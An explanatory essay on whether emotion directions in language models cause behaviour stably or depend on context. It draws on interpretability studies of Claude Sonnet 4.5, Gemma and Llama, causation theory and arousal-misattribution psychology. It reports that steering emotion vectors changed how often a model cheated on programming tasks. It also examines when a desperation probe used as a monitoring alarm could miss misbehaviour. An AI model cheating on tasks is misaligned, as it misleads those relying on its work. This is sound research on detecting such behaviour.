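# Are emotion directions in language models stable causes of behaviour or products of context?

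## What is an emotion direction, and what would make it stable?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model runs the text so far through many layers of arithmetic, each of which produces long lists of numbers. Researchers can find patterns in those numbers that correspond to particular concepts. An emotion direction is such a pattern for an emotion word like "desperate", "calm" or "afraid", computed from text that depicts the emotion. Researchers can then measure how strongly the pattern is present as the model runs, or add more of it and see how the model's behaviour changes.

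Most current work on the subject starts from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues' *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They computed 171 of these directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and found that adding some of them changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that a spike in the desperation direction could serve as an early warning of many kinds of bad behaviour. This use assumes that the direction pushes a model toward bad behaviour wherever it is active. If its effect depends on the task, the character the model is playing, the earlier conversation or the language, the same reading could indicate bad behaviour in one situation but not in another.

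Researchers can study how emotion directions affect behaviour without settling whether the model has any subjective experience of emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their findings do not imply that it does.

### Activations, probes and steering

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, the model passes a list of numbers up the stack, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This list is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers, and each activation holds 4,608 numbers.

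Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 4,608 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,608 dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space, also written as a list of 4,608 numbers.

A probe measures how far an activation points along a direction. For an activation *h* and a direction *v* of length 1, the reading is the dot product *h · v*, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Probing leaves the model unchanged, but steering replaces *h* with *h + αv* while the model runs, where α is a number the researcher picks, and the later layers compute from the altered activation. Sofroniew and colleagues state α as a fraction of the average length of the activations at the layer in question, so at strength 0.1, in a layer where activations have an average length of 50, steering adds a vector of length 5. Steerability is the change in a behaviour per unit of steering, and it is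 negative when the behaviour moves the opposite way from the one intended.

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular arrows and −1 for opposite ones. Two arrows picked at random in 4,608 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.015, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.25 is therefore far more agreement than chance would give, but the arrows are still about 75 degrees apart.

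### How to compute an emotion direction

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories, each about a paragraph long, in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions. The model wrote twelve stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion and 205,200 in all. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the intended emotion was present. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the whole procedure on Gemma 2 27B with newly written stories. Hollowell also quantified the check, finding that 298 of 300 sampled stories clearly depicted their emotion and none used the emotion word itself.

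The next step is to run the stories back through the model and record its activations. The opening of a story may not have shown the emotion yet, so the averaging starts at the 50th token. Write *a(s)* for the average activation over the rest of story *s*, and *S(e)* for the 1,200 stories about emotion *e*. The mean for the emotion is

$$m_e=\frac{1}{1200}\sum_{s\in S(e)}a(s)$$

and subtracting the mean across all the emotions gives a raw direction:

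$$u_e=m_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{f=1}^{171}m_f$$

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction with characters. It also means that the "calm" direction separates calm stories from the average emotional story, not from neutral prose, so a different list of emotion words would yield a somewhat different "calm" direction. This matters when comparing studies. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), on simulated legal testimony, applies the same averaging and subtraction to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 23 emotions and 125 stories for each. Each emotion is therefore compared with 22 others, rather than 170 as in the original list.

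Raw directions still respond to things that have nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed their principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most. They kept enough components to explain 50% of the variance and removed from each emotion direction whatever lay along them. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, write this step out as

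$$v_e=u_e-\sum_{k=1}^{K}(u_e\cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

where the *p*'s are the neutral components, each of length 1. On Gemma, Hollowell found that it removed 18% of the variance in the raw directions. The clean-up is perhaps less crucial than it sounds, since Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without it.

This procedure gives one direction per emotion at each layer, and most of the published results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way up. The original paper includes the prompts and the word list but not the full set of stories, the neutral transcripts or the number of layers in the model. Anyone who repeats the work therefore has to generate new stories and transcripts, which makes exact replication harder but helps show how much the choice of material matters.

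### Does the probe pick up emotion or vocabulary?

A direction computed from emotional stories might only detect sad words and exclamation marks. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to rule this out with twelve user messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, a user who has been out of work for 18 months has just received an eviction notice; in another, a daughter has taken her first steps. They compared the activation at the last token before the model's reply with each of the twelve matching emotion directions. The intended direction generally stood out for each message. The "loving" direction rose on all twelve, including those about a break-in and a stolen promotion, which the researchers connect to the assistant's readiness to reply with empathy. So, at least at that token, the probe reflects both the user's situation and the tone of the coming reply.

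In a second test, a user reports having taken Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers vary the dose from safe to dangerous while keeping the wording almost the same. According to Anthropic, the "afraid" reading rises and the "calm" reading falls as the dose becomes life-threatening. No emotional word changes, so the probe must be responding to what the number means. In a related prompt, where the user feels great and wants more pills, the "terrified" readings for 1,000 and 8,000 mg are similar in early layers and separate only in late ones. This is a good reason to take measurements in fairly late layers.

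The dose test is the stronger of the two because it rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Both tests are small and use messages to an assistant. They show that the probes can detect an emotional situation that nobody has named, but not that a given reading means the same thing in a contract dispute as in a medical emergency.

Researchers also look at the passages in large text collections that give the highest readings. Hollowell found that in Gemma, at least 52% of the directions peaked on a token that carries no concept by itself. Even when a document contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The surrounding passage may well be about the emotion, but a high reading on one token is weak evidence of what the direction represents.

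### Four things "stable" can mean

A direction has a *stable reading* if the same degree of an emotion gives the same probe value whatever the task, speaker or language. A gauge needs this property, but it is hard to test because we need another way to know that two situations involve the same degree of the emotion. The Tylenol sentences avoid this problem by varying only the dose. This gives an ordering of doses within one sentence, but not a common scale for comparing that sentence with a failing piece of code.

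*Stable relations* means that the directions keep the same arrangement relative to one another. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, fear lies close to anxiety, while joy and sadness have a negative cosine. The main axis follows valence, how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings over the 45 emotions for which ratings were available. Another axis follows arousal, how activated or quiet an emotion is, with a correlation of 0.66. This arrangement can persist even if every direction changes, because rotating all the directions together leaves the cosines between them the same. Van der Ben and colleagues describe something similar in two small open models, where the overall arrangement of emotions stayed similar across two sets of stories but the valence axis shifted with the stories.

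*Stable recovery* means that the recipe returns the same direction from different material, such as other stories, dialogues or text in another language. The test is the cosine between the old and new directions, which is meaningful only within one layer of one model. The 4,608 numbers in a Gemma activation do not correspond one by one to anything in Claude, so a Gemma direction and a Claude direction have no meaningful cosine. When Hollowell recovers much of the original structure in Gemma, the match is therefore in how the emotions relate to one another.

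A direction has a *stable effect* if adding the same amount of it shifts behaviour by the same amount, or at least the same way, in every context. This property determines whether a direction is a stable cause, and none of the others guarantees it. Two sets of stories could give the same "desperate" direction, with a cosine of 1, and adding it could still make a model cheat more in one task and less in another. A probe could also track an emotion accurately across a hundred tasks in which the emotion has no effect on behaviour.

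### When is a direction a cause?

Steering is an experiment, and philosophers of science have worked out in some detail what this kind of experiment can establish. On the interventionist account of causation, whose best-known defender is James Woodward, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* defines an intervention as an unconfounded manipulation, meaning that if it changes E at all, it does so only through C. A randomized trial is the standard example.

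Steering can test whether an emotion direction causes a behaviour, whereas a probe can only show that the two are correlated. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, considers a cause X that has two separate effects, Y and Z. Y and Z are correlated across a wide range of conditions, but changing Y directly does not change Z. Suppose that X is an impossible programming task, Y is the reading on a "desperate" probe, and Z is the chance that the model cheats. The reading could predict cheating in every task tried so far without helping to cause it. Testing more tasks of the same kind would not reveal this, but steering, which changes Y directly, would.

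Steering can be compared with Woodward's definition of an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out in four conditions. The intervention must take full control of C, the supposed cause, away from C's usual causes. It must not reach E, the supposed effect, by any route that bypasses C. It must not itself result from something that affects E by another route. And it must leave E's other causes as they were.

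Steering adds to whatever the prompt has already produced, so it does not take full control. That seems harmless, because comparing runs with and without the addition still isolates its effect. Bypass routes are a more serious worry. Adding *v* also moves the activation along every other direction that has a non-zero cosine with *v*, and emotion directions are far from perpendicular to one another. Sofroniew and colleagues list "desperate" and "desper" among the tokens that the "calm" direction makes less likely, so a researcher who adds desperation is probably also reducing calm. If cheating then rose, the researcher could not tell which change was responsible. Interventionists also grade causes by specificity, roughly how close a cause comes to having a single effect and that effect a single cause. An emotion direction is unlikely to be very specific in this sense, but it could still be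 a cause.

An emotion direction could depend on context and still cause behaviour. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) compares two cases. In the first, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. She would also have shattered it ten feet to the right, a minute later, or in somewhat different wind. In the second, Suzy throws nothing, but Billy has promised her that he will smash the bottle with a rock if she scratches her nose, and otherwise leave it alone. She scratches her nose, he throws, and the bottle breaks. The breakage depends on the scratch as truly as it depended on her throw, but without the promise the scratch would have done nothing. Woodward calls such a relation sensitive and observes that people tend to find it defective as a causal claim, with some denying that it is causal at all.

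Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, explain the more permissive reading, in which an effect must depend on its cause in some circumstances, including the actual ones, but need not in all. Pressing the gas pedal explains why a car sped up, even though pressing it would do nothing if the pedal were disconnected from the motor. By this standard, a direction that raises cheating in one task and lowers it in another is a cause of cheating in both, though an unstable one.

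Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish stability from a narrower sense of invariance. Invariance is about how far the cause itself can change before the rule fails. A spring, for example, pulls back in proportion to its stretch until someone stretches it too far. Stability is about how much everything else can change while the rule still holds. For an emotion direction, invariance therefore concerns the range of steering strengths, α, and stability concerns context. Either can fail, and if an experiment uses a different strength in every task, we cannot tell which one did.

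Nobody can test a direction in every possible context, so it matters which ones to try. Knobe, in *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, imagines a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. In that society, changing a woman's genes for skin colour would change whether she can read. The connection passes the minimal test for causation, but most people still refuse to say that her genes made her illiterate, because they readily think of a society without the racism. Woodward replies that whether a relation survives a given change is a matter of fact, while people's values help decide which changes they consider. For a direction that someone hopes to use as a gauge, the relevant changes are those that occur in a model's everyday use, such as a new task, a long conversation, an assigned character or a user who writes in Turkish.

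### A worked example with two numbers

Shrink an activation to two numbers, and let the emotion direction be *v* = (1, 0). Let a behaviour score measure how strongly the model leans toward cheating. Close to its current activation, one can describe how the model responds by two sensitivities, the change in the score per unit of movement along each axis. Suppose they are (0.6, 0.2) in task A and (−0.3, 0.7) in task B. Steering with 2*v* adds (2, 0) to the activation, and the score changes by

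- task A: 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.2 = +1.2
- task B: 2 × (−0.3) + 0 × 0.7 = −0.6

The reading of a probe along *v* rises by exactly 2 in both tasks, but the effect changes sign. Steerability is 0.6 in task A and −0.3 in task B.

The interventionist definition of a causal effect has room for this. As *Causation and Manipulability* explains, when causes combine in a non-linear way, the effect of changing C from *x′* to *x* has to be relative to background circumstances *B*:

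$$\text{effect of } C \text{ on } E \text{ in } B \;=\; E_{\text{do}(x),\,B}-E_{\text{do}(x'),\,B}$$

where "do" marks a value that an intervention has set. Here the effect is +1.2 with task A as background and −0.6 with task B, and there is no such thing as the effect of *v* until someone names the task. A study that pooled the two tasks would report an average of +0.3, a weak push toward cheating, which is wrong about both.

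None of this requires the model to be erratic. Write *x* and *y* for the two coordinates and let *c* be a signal that is 0 in task A and 1 in task B. A single fixed rule then produces both sets of sensitivities:

$$\text{score}=(0.6-0.9c)\,x+(0.2+0.5c)\,y$$

The rule never changes, and it looks unstable only if we leave out *c*. Blanchard and colleagues give a medical example with the same structure. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" holds for low-density cholesterol but fails for high-density cholesterol, so the claim becomes stable once we specify the kind. In the same way, a claim about desperation might become reliable once we specify the kind of task.

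One could instead look for a direction that has about the same effect in both tasks. In this example, each unit of (0.49, 0.87) raises the score by about 0.47 in either task. But its cosine with *v* is only 0.49. Its effect on cheating is steady because it is largely a cheating direction, so it would be misleading to keep calling it desperation.

The arithmetic is also simpler than a real network, where the sensitivities hold only near the starting activation. A large enough change can move the activation to a region where they have different values.

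Suppose that in another language the model represents the same emotion along a different direction *w* = (0.25, 0.97), whose cosine with *v* is 0.25. Steering with 2*v* now moves the activation only 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 along *w*, a quarter of what the researcher intended. Moving it the full 2 units would require adding 8*v*, and most of that change would be perpendicular to *w*, affecting whatever else the model represents there. The probe would also underestimate the emotion. A passage in that language that moves the activation 2 units along *w* raises the reading on *v* by only 0.5, so an alarm set to go off at a rise of 1 would not go off.

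## What do arousal misattribution experiments show about emotion and context?

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people. They arouse participants in a fixed way, with a drug or a few minutes of exercise, then put them in different situations and compare what they feel and do. If the same arousal leads to anger in one situation and joy in another, the arousal alone cannot determine the emotion.

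William James argued that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes, so fear feels unlike anger because the body behaves differently. Walter Cannon objected in 1927 that these changes are much the same across emotions. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer tried to combine parts of both views in *Cognitive, Social, and Physiological Determinants of Emotional State* (1962). Their two-factor theory holds that arousal determines how strong an emotion is, while the person's understanding of the situation determines which emotion it is. People who feel aroused without knowing why look for an explanation and label the feeling accordingly. When they pick the wrong source, psychologists call it misattribution of arousal.

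### The adrenaline experiment

Schachter and Singer told 184 male students that the study was testing how a vitamin compound called "Suproxin" affects eyesight. They actually injected the students with adrenaline or, in the placebo group, salt water. Adrenaline makes the heart pound, the hands shake and the face flush. They told the *informed* group to expect these effects and the *ignorant* group that the injection had no side effects. They told the *misinformed* group to expect numb feet, itching and a slight headache, which adrenaline does not cause.

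Each student then waited with a confederate, an actor posing as another participant. In the euphoric version, the confederate threw balls of paper at a wastebasket, flew paper planes and played with a hula hoop. In the angry version, both men filled in a long and increasingly insulting questionnaire. For one item, they had to say how many men their mother had had affairs with, and the lowest option was "4 and under". The confederate complained more and more, then tore up the questionnaire and walked out. Schachter and Singer did not include a misinformed group in the angry version.

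Observers behind a one-way mirror scored each student's behaviour. Afterwards the students rated how happy and how irritated they felt, on separate scales from 0 to 4. The mood score is happiness minus irritation, so it ranges from −4 to 4.

| Group | Mood with euphoric confederate | Euphoric activity | Mood with angry confederate | Angry behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenaline, informed | 0.98 | 12.7 | 1.91 | −0.18 |
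| Adrenaline, ignorant | 1.78 | 18.3 | 1.39 | 2.28 |
| Adrenaline, misinformed | 1.90 | 22.6 | – | – |
| Placebo | 1.61 | 16.0 | 1.63 | 0.79 |

Students who had no explanation for their symptoms ended up closer to the confederate's mood than students who did. With the euphoric confederate, both the ignorant and the misinformed groups were significantly happier than the informed group. This result made the experiment famous, but all three groups had received adrenaline. We need the placebo group to tell what the adrenaline did, and the evidence from that comparison is weak. In the euphoric version, the placebo group's mood did not differ significantly from that of any adrenaline group. In the angry version, the ignorant group behaved more angrily than the placebo group, but its mood was not significantly worse. Every group in the angry version reported feeling more happy than irritated. Schachter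 and Singer suspected that the students, who were earning course credit, did not want to complain to the experimenter.

Subtracting the placebo scores from the ignorant group's gives the effect of unexplained adrenaline, which is +0.17 with the euphoric confederate and −0.24 with the angry one. These signs match the theory's prediction that the same injection pushes mood in opposite directions depending on the context. But both shifts are tiny on a scale eight points wide, and either could easily be due to chance.

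Schachter was aware of the problem. In a follow-up with Ladd Wheeler, also from 1962, he described the differences between adrenaline and placebo as significant "at best, at borderline levels". According to Replication Index's critical blog post *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (2019), participants in the follow-up received adrenaline, a placebo or a sedative and then watched a funny film. The adrenaline group seemed more amused than the placebo group, but again the difference was not significant. The post also quotes a letter in which Schachter complained that the label "ns", for "not significant", in four of the original paper's tables was meaningless because "Nothing was tested".

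Replication Index concludes that the theory never had empirical support. That is slightly overstated, because a non-significant difference between small groups does not show that adrenaline had no effect. Still, neither experiment gives much reason to believe that the same arousal can become either of two emotions.

Even the difference between the informed group and the others has another possible explanation. In Calvert-Boyanowsky and Leventhal's *The role of information in attenuating behavioral responses to stress* (1975), experimenters told 80 women to expect either signs of arousal or irrelevant symptoms, and said the cause would be either a noise or the threat of a shock. Women who heard the accurate list of symptoms did less to avoid the shock, whichever cause the experimenters named. Knowing what to expect may therefore calm people. Schachter and Singer's informed students also knew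 what to expect, which could explain their milder reactions even if they didn't attribute their arousal to the injection.

### Later attempts with unexplained arousal

Two 1979 experiments went against the theory more directly. Marshall and Zimbardo, in *Affective Consequences of Inadequately Explained Physiological Arousal*, repeated the euphoric version with adrenaline and a misleading explanation. Their participants took on the confederate's good mood no more than placebo participants did, and a larger dose made participants feel worse. Maslach, in *Negative Emotional Biasing of Unexplained Arousal*, used hypnosis instead of a drug, suggesting that participants would feel aroused on a cue and forget the source of the feeling. They reported negative emotions whether the confederate was happy or angry.

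These results suggest that the situation alone does not determine which emotion people feel when they have unexplained arousal. A racing heart with no apparent cause is unpleasant, and perhaps alarming, so it inclines people toward negative emotions from the start. Schachter and Singer replied to both experiments in the same volume of the journal, but reviews from the period were critical of the theory. *A review of research on Schachter's theory of emotion and the misattribution of arousal* (Cotton, 1981) judged it poorly supported, though not necessarily disproven. *The Schachter Theory of Emotion* (Reisenzein, 1983) found adequate support for only one of its main predictions, that misattributed arousal from an unrelated source can intensify an emotion. It found no convincing evidence that emotion requires arousal, or that people create an emotion by labelling arousal they cannot explain.

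More recent evidence has not supported the stronger claim. *Schachter and Singer (1962)*, an online note to Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, reports that later experiments failed to replicate Schachter and Singer's result. Barrett might be expected to welcome that result, since she is a leading defender of constructionism, the view that people assemble emotions from general ingredients and context. Cano Rodilla, Beauducel and Leue's *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors* (2016) failed to reproduce a related finding from an earlier study, that giving people another explanation for their anxiety weakens a brain signal that follows mistakes. The effect did not appear even among participants with below-average anxiety.

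### The bridge study

*Some Evidence for Heightened Sexual Attraction Under Conditions of High Anxiety* (Dutton and Aron, 1974) reports the other famous experiment in this literature. An attractive female interviewer approached men on two bridges in North Vancouver. One was a swaying suspension bridge, five feet wide, with low cable handrails and a 230-foot drop. The other was a solid cedar bridge ten feet above a stream. The men were aged 18 to 35 and were not with a woman. The interviewer asked them to write a short story about a picture of a young woman, then offered her phone number in case they wanted to hear more about the study. Raters scored the stories for sexual content from 1 to 5.

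Stories from the suspension bridge averaged 2.47, against 1.41 from the low bridge. Of the men who took the number, 9 of 18 from the suspension bridge called, compared with 2 of 16 from the other. When a man did the interviewing, neither measure differed significantly between bridges. (The average story scores for the male interviewer were 0.80 and 0.61, which is odd on a scale that starts at 1.)

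The men chose which bridge to cross, so the bridge was not an intervention in Woodward's sense. A taste for thrills could make a man more likely both to cross a high bridge and to call a stranger. Dutton and Aron saw this problem and ran a second study using only visitors to the suspension bridge. They interviewed some of them on the bridge and others in a nearby park at least ten minutes after crossing. Sexual content was again higher on the bridge (2.99 against 1.92), and they reported that 13 of 20 men in the bridge group called, compared with 7 of 23 in the park group.

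Szczucka (2012), in *Attraction at first fright*, found a mistake in the last of those figures. Only 19 men in the park had accepted the number, so the comparison should be 13 of 20 with 7 of 19. That gives p = .08, which means a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the bridge made no difference. Szczucka also points out that men on the suspension bridge were about as likely as the others to accept the phone number. If arousal was making the interviewer more attractive, the effect should have been visible then. Instead it appeared in calls the men made later, when their arousal had presumably faded.

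Dutton and Aron's third study was a laboratory experiment in which 80 male students expected either a painful electric shock or a mild tingle, apparently decided by a coin toss. Those who expected pain were more attracted to a woman who was waiting for her own shock. They rated her 3.7 or 3.4 out of 5, depending on which shock she expected, while the other men rated her 2.9 or 2.7. The design avoids the problem of men choosing their own bridge, but the result fits misattribution rather badly, because a man who has just been told he will receive a painful shock knows why he is nervous.

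*Romantic attraction* (Kenrick and Cialdini, 1977) offers a simpler account, that people like a companion because company makes a frightening wait less frightening. Dutton and Aron's own figures fit this account. Men who expected a strong shock reported less anxiety when the woman was there (3.17 or 3.05) than when they waited with another man (3.80).

The basic effect has not always replicated. FORRT's replication database entry, *Some evidence for heightened sexual attraction under conditions of high anxiety*, lists only one paper, in which Kenrick, Cialdini and Linder (1979) reported four failures to find the effect. But *Arousal and Attraction* (Allen, Kenrick and colleagues, 1989) used a similar method and found more attraction among frightened men. Kenrick and Linder worked on both papers. The effect may well be real, but the bridge study is weak evidence for it and even weaker evidence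 for the textbook explanation.

### When arousal amplifies a reaction

The best-supported theory in this literature, Dolf Zillmann's excitation transfer, is more modest. According to Zillmann, bodily arousal fades slowly, so what is left over from one event can intensify the reaction to the next, but the next event determines what kind of reaction it is. In a 1972 experiment by Zillmann, Katcher and Milavsky, strenuous exercise made men give stronger electric shocks to someone who had provoked them, but it had no such effect on unprovoked men.

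Cantor, Zillmann and Bryant (1975) showed in *Enhancement of experienced sexual arousal in response to erotic stimuli through misattribution* that timing also matters. They used a pretest to divide recovery from exercise into three phases. In the first, people were highly aroused and knew why. In the second, they were still aroused but thought they had recovered. In the third, they had recovered. In the main experiment, everyone did the same exercise and then watched the same erotic film during one of the three phases. Those who watched it in the second phase reported more sexual arousal than either of the other groups. If arousal simply energized every reaction, the effect should have been largest right after exercise, when arousal was highest.

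In White, Fishbein and Rutstein's *Passionate Love and the Misattribution of Arousal* (1981), men ran in place for either two minutes or fifteen seconds and then watched a video of a woman made up to look attractive or unattractive. The men who ran longer liked the attractive woman more and the unattractive woman less. A second experiment used a recording of a comedy routine or a gruesome killing to arouse the men, and a dull recording about frogs for comparison. Both arousing recordings had the same effect as the longer run, so the pleasantness of the source did not seem to matter.

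The effect of arousal can also reverse when the social setting changes. In *Attraction Increases and Decreases as a Function of Emotion-Attribution and Appropriate Social Cues*, Dienstbier (1979) startled blindfolded participants in a supposed study of balance. The startle increased liking for the experimenter in some pairings but reduced it when the participant and experimenter were both men. *Construct Accessibility and the Misattribution of Arousal* (Sinclair, Hoffman and colleagues, 1994) tested a subtler kind of context. Participants encountered positive, negative or neutral concepts without noticing their purpose, and then exercised or sat still. Among those who exercised and rated their mood after a delay, the ratings shifted in the direction of the concepts' emotional tone. I put less weight on this result because priming studies from that period have a mixed replication record.

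Results conflict on whether people must be mistaken about the source of their arousal for it to affect their responses. Cantor and colleagues found no transfer while people could attribute their arousal to the exercise. But Foster, Witcher and colleagues' 1998 meta-analysis of 33 experiments, *Arousal and Attraction: Evidence for Automatic and Controlled Processes*, found that arousal affects attraction even when its source is obvious. Allen and colleagues also found that drawing people's attention to the real source did not remove the effect. They prefer an account they call response facilitation, in which arousal strengthens whatever response the situation already favours, without requiring misattribution. The evidence that arousal amplifies responses is therefore stronger than the evidence for misattribution.

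### The same dose in different contexts

Whatever the mechanism, the design of the better experiments carries over to steering. The researcher gives the same dose in every context and, within each context, compares cases with the dose to cases without it. For an outcome *Y* in context *c*, the effect of the dose is

$$\Delta(c)=\bar{Y}_{\text{dose}}(c)-\bar{Y}_{\text{no dose}}(c)$$

and the effect is stable if Δ(*c*) stays about the same as *c* changes.

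Each context needs its own comparison because context changes behaviour by itself. Men prefer the attractive woman with or without running first, and a model may cheat more on an impossible programming task with or without steering. The dose has to stay fixed across contexts, or a difference between them could come from the dose. A fixed dose separates a failure of stability from a failure of invariance, in the previous section's terms.

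Averaging across contexts can hide the effect completely. If men rated the attractive woman 4 points above neutral and the unattractive woman 4 points below, and running multiplied both reactions by 1.5, the ratings would move to +6 and −6. Δ would be +2 for the attractive woman and −2 for the unattractive one. The average Δ would be zero, and anyone who saw only that average would conclude that running has no effect on attraction.

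The first bridge study also does not establish that the effect depended on the interviewer's sex. The share of men who called rose from 12.5% to 50% with the female interviewer and from 17% to 29% with the male one. Only the first increase is statistically significant, but the right test compares the two increases with each other. That test would have little chance of detecting a difference, because only 13 men had taken the male interviewer's number.

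Language models suit this design better than people do. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without the vector, which avoids the problem that different sorts of people may choose to cross different bridges. The vector is also the same every time, whereas adrenaline affects some people more than others. Steering still needs a placebo, because adding any large vector might disturb a model enough to change its behaviour. A suitable control is a vector of the same length in a random direction. If the "desperate" vector and a random vector raise cheating equally, the increase is not specific to desperation.

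### Adrenaline has no label

Adrenaline produces a pounding heart and shaking hands, and in Schachter and Singer's theory the situation determines which emotion the person feels. An "angry" vector comes from stories about angry characters, so it already carries information about anger and probably about what angry people tend to do. Steering a model with it is more like giving a student adrenaline and telling him that he is angry than giving him adrenaline alone.

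We should therefore expect an "angry" vector to depend on context less than adrenaline does. If the vector made a model more hostile in one task and friendlier in another, that would be more surprising than the same adrenaline injection making one student cheerful and another irritable, because the vector's label was supposed to specify the emotion.

A closer counterpart to the injection is a general arousal axis, like the one Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It may still carry some valence, for instance if the activated emotions on the list are mostly unpleasant. With *a* as the arousal axis and *b* as a valence axis of length 1, a researcher can remove the overlap:

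$$a'=a-(a\cdot b)\,b$$

The result is perpendicular to the valence axis, but it still comes from emotional stories and has some emotional content. Adrenaline may not be neutral either, if Maslach was right that unexplained arousal feels bad.

A student can notice a racing heart and wonder what caused it, but steering doesn't require the model to look for an explanation. Misattribution may therefore have no counterpart in a model. Response facilitation applies more easily to models, because it only requires arousal to strengthen whatever tendency is already there.

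### What each result would show

Suppose a researcher steers with the arousal axis and the "angry" vector at the same strength across twenty varied tasks, alongside random vectors.

If the "angry" vector raised hostility by about the same amount in all twenty tasks, it would be a stable cause of hostility across them. If it always raised hostility but by very different amounts, we could predict that hostility would rise but not by how much. An alarm based on the vector's reading might then need a separate threshold for each kind of task.

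If the effect changed sign between tasks, the next step would be to measure which way the model leans on each task without steering. Under response facilitation, the vector should increase hostility where the model already leans toward it and reduce hostility where the model leans toward being conciliatory, just as running made men's opinions of the two women more extreme. The researcher could use the model's leaning to predict the sign of the effect, then check the prediction on new tasks. If it held, the vector's effect would depend on context in a predictable way, and its reading would be informative to anyone who also knew the model's starting tendency. If the signs followed no discernible pattern, the reading would be little help in predicting hostility on an untested task.

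Comparing the two vectors would help to show whether the "angry" vector does more than add arousal. If the arousal axis amplified whatever emotion was already present while the "angry" vector produced hostility in every context, the hostility would be coming from the "angry" vector's emotional content. If both only amplified the existing emotion, the "angry" vector would be acting mostly as a source of arousal. If neither changed hostility more than a random vector did, there would be no evidence that the "angry" direction causes hostile behaviour at that strength, though the probe might still detect angry situations accurately.

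## Do human emotions have fixed signatures, and what would each answer predict for a model?

Schachter and Singer assumed that bodily arousal is much the same in every emotion, but many psychologists disagree. According to basic-emotion theory, fear, anger and a few other emotions each have their own signature, a set of changes in the face, body and brain that marks the emotion in any situation. According to constructionism, emotions have no such signatures, and people assemble each instance of emotion from more general ingredients.

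The dispute about human emotions is useful here because both sides have had to work out what would count as a fixed signature, and some of the animal experiments closely resemble steering. But it cannot settle how a language model works, because it is about people.

### Basic-emotion theory

Paul Ekman came to this view after finding that people in very different cultures agree about which facial expressions go with which emotions. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) argues that there are several separate emotions, which differ in more than how pleasant or activating they feel, and that they evolved to deal with recurring problems such as danger and loss. His list contains anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise, and possibly a few more, such as shame and awe.

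The theory allows for a lot of variety because it treats each basic emotion as a family of states with a shared theme. Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen described more than 60 angry expressions. In all of them the brows come down and together, the upper eyelids rise and the lips tighten, while other muscles vary with what provoked the anger and whether the person is trying to control it. But every instance must have the theme, not just typical ones, and Ekman does not accept that the families blur into one another.

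Ekman also expects each emotion to have a pattern of brain activity that no other mental activity produces, though he admits that this goes far beyond the data he had. The evidence on the body was better. He and his colleagues had found different bodily patterns in anger, fear and disgust, and they found them again among the Minangkabau of Western Sumatra. Blood goes to the hands in anger, which would help with fighting, and to the large muscles in fear, which would help with running. They found no such pattern for enjoyment or surprise, which Ekman explains by saying that neither calls for any particular action.

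Ekman does not predict that an emotion always leads to the same behaviour, and he knew of no observations showing that any emotion does. Someone who hears from a doctor that they may have a fatal illness is afraid but has nothing to run from. He suggests that their body may get ready to run anyway. So a fixed signature could accompany very different actions.

Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, made a stronger claim about causes. In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998), he argued that mammals share a small set of emotional systems deep in the brain, including one for fear and one for rage. Much of his evidence came from interventions on the brain. An electric current in the right place can make an animal flee or attack, and animals will work to turn some of these currents on and others off. A stable emotion direction in a model would work similarly, so strengthening it would produce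 the emotion's typical behaviour.

### Constructionism

*Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (Russell, 2003) begins with the variety of things that people call fear. Alice meets a bear in the woods, freezes and then runs. She also squashes a spider she knows is harmless, speeds to the airport when she fears missing a flight, buys bonds when she fears share prices will fall, and phones the doctor when she fears her child is ill. Russell asks what these episodes have in common, apart from the word "fear", that other episodes lack.

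His own account starts with core affect, a feeling that combines some degree of pleasure or displeasure with some degree of arousal. People always have it, much as they always have some sense of how warm they are, and by itself it isn't about anything. Alice's displeasure and arousal become about the bear when she attributes them to it. The episode counts as fear if enough of its parts resemble those of a typical case. In his account, no separate state of fear produces those parts.

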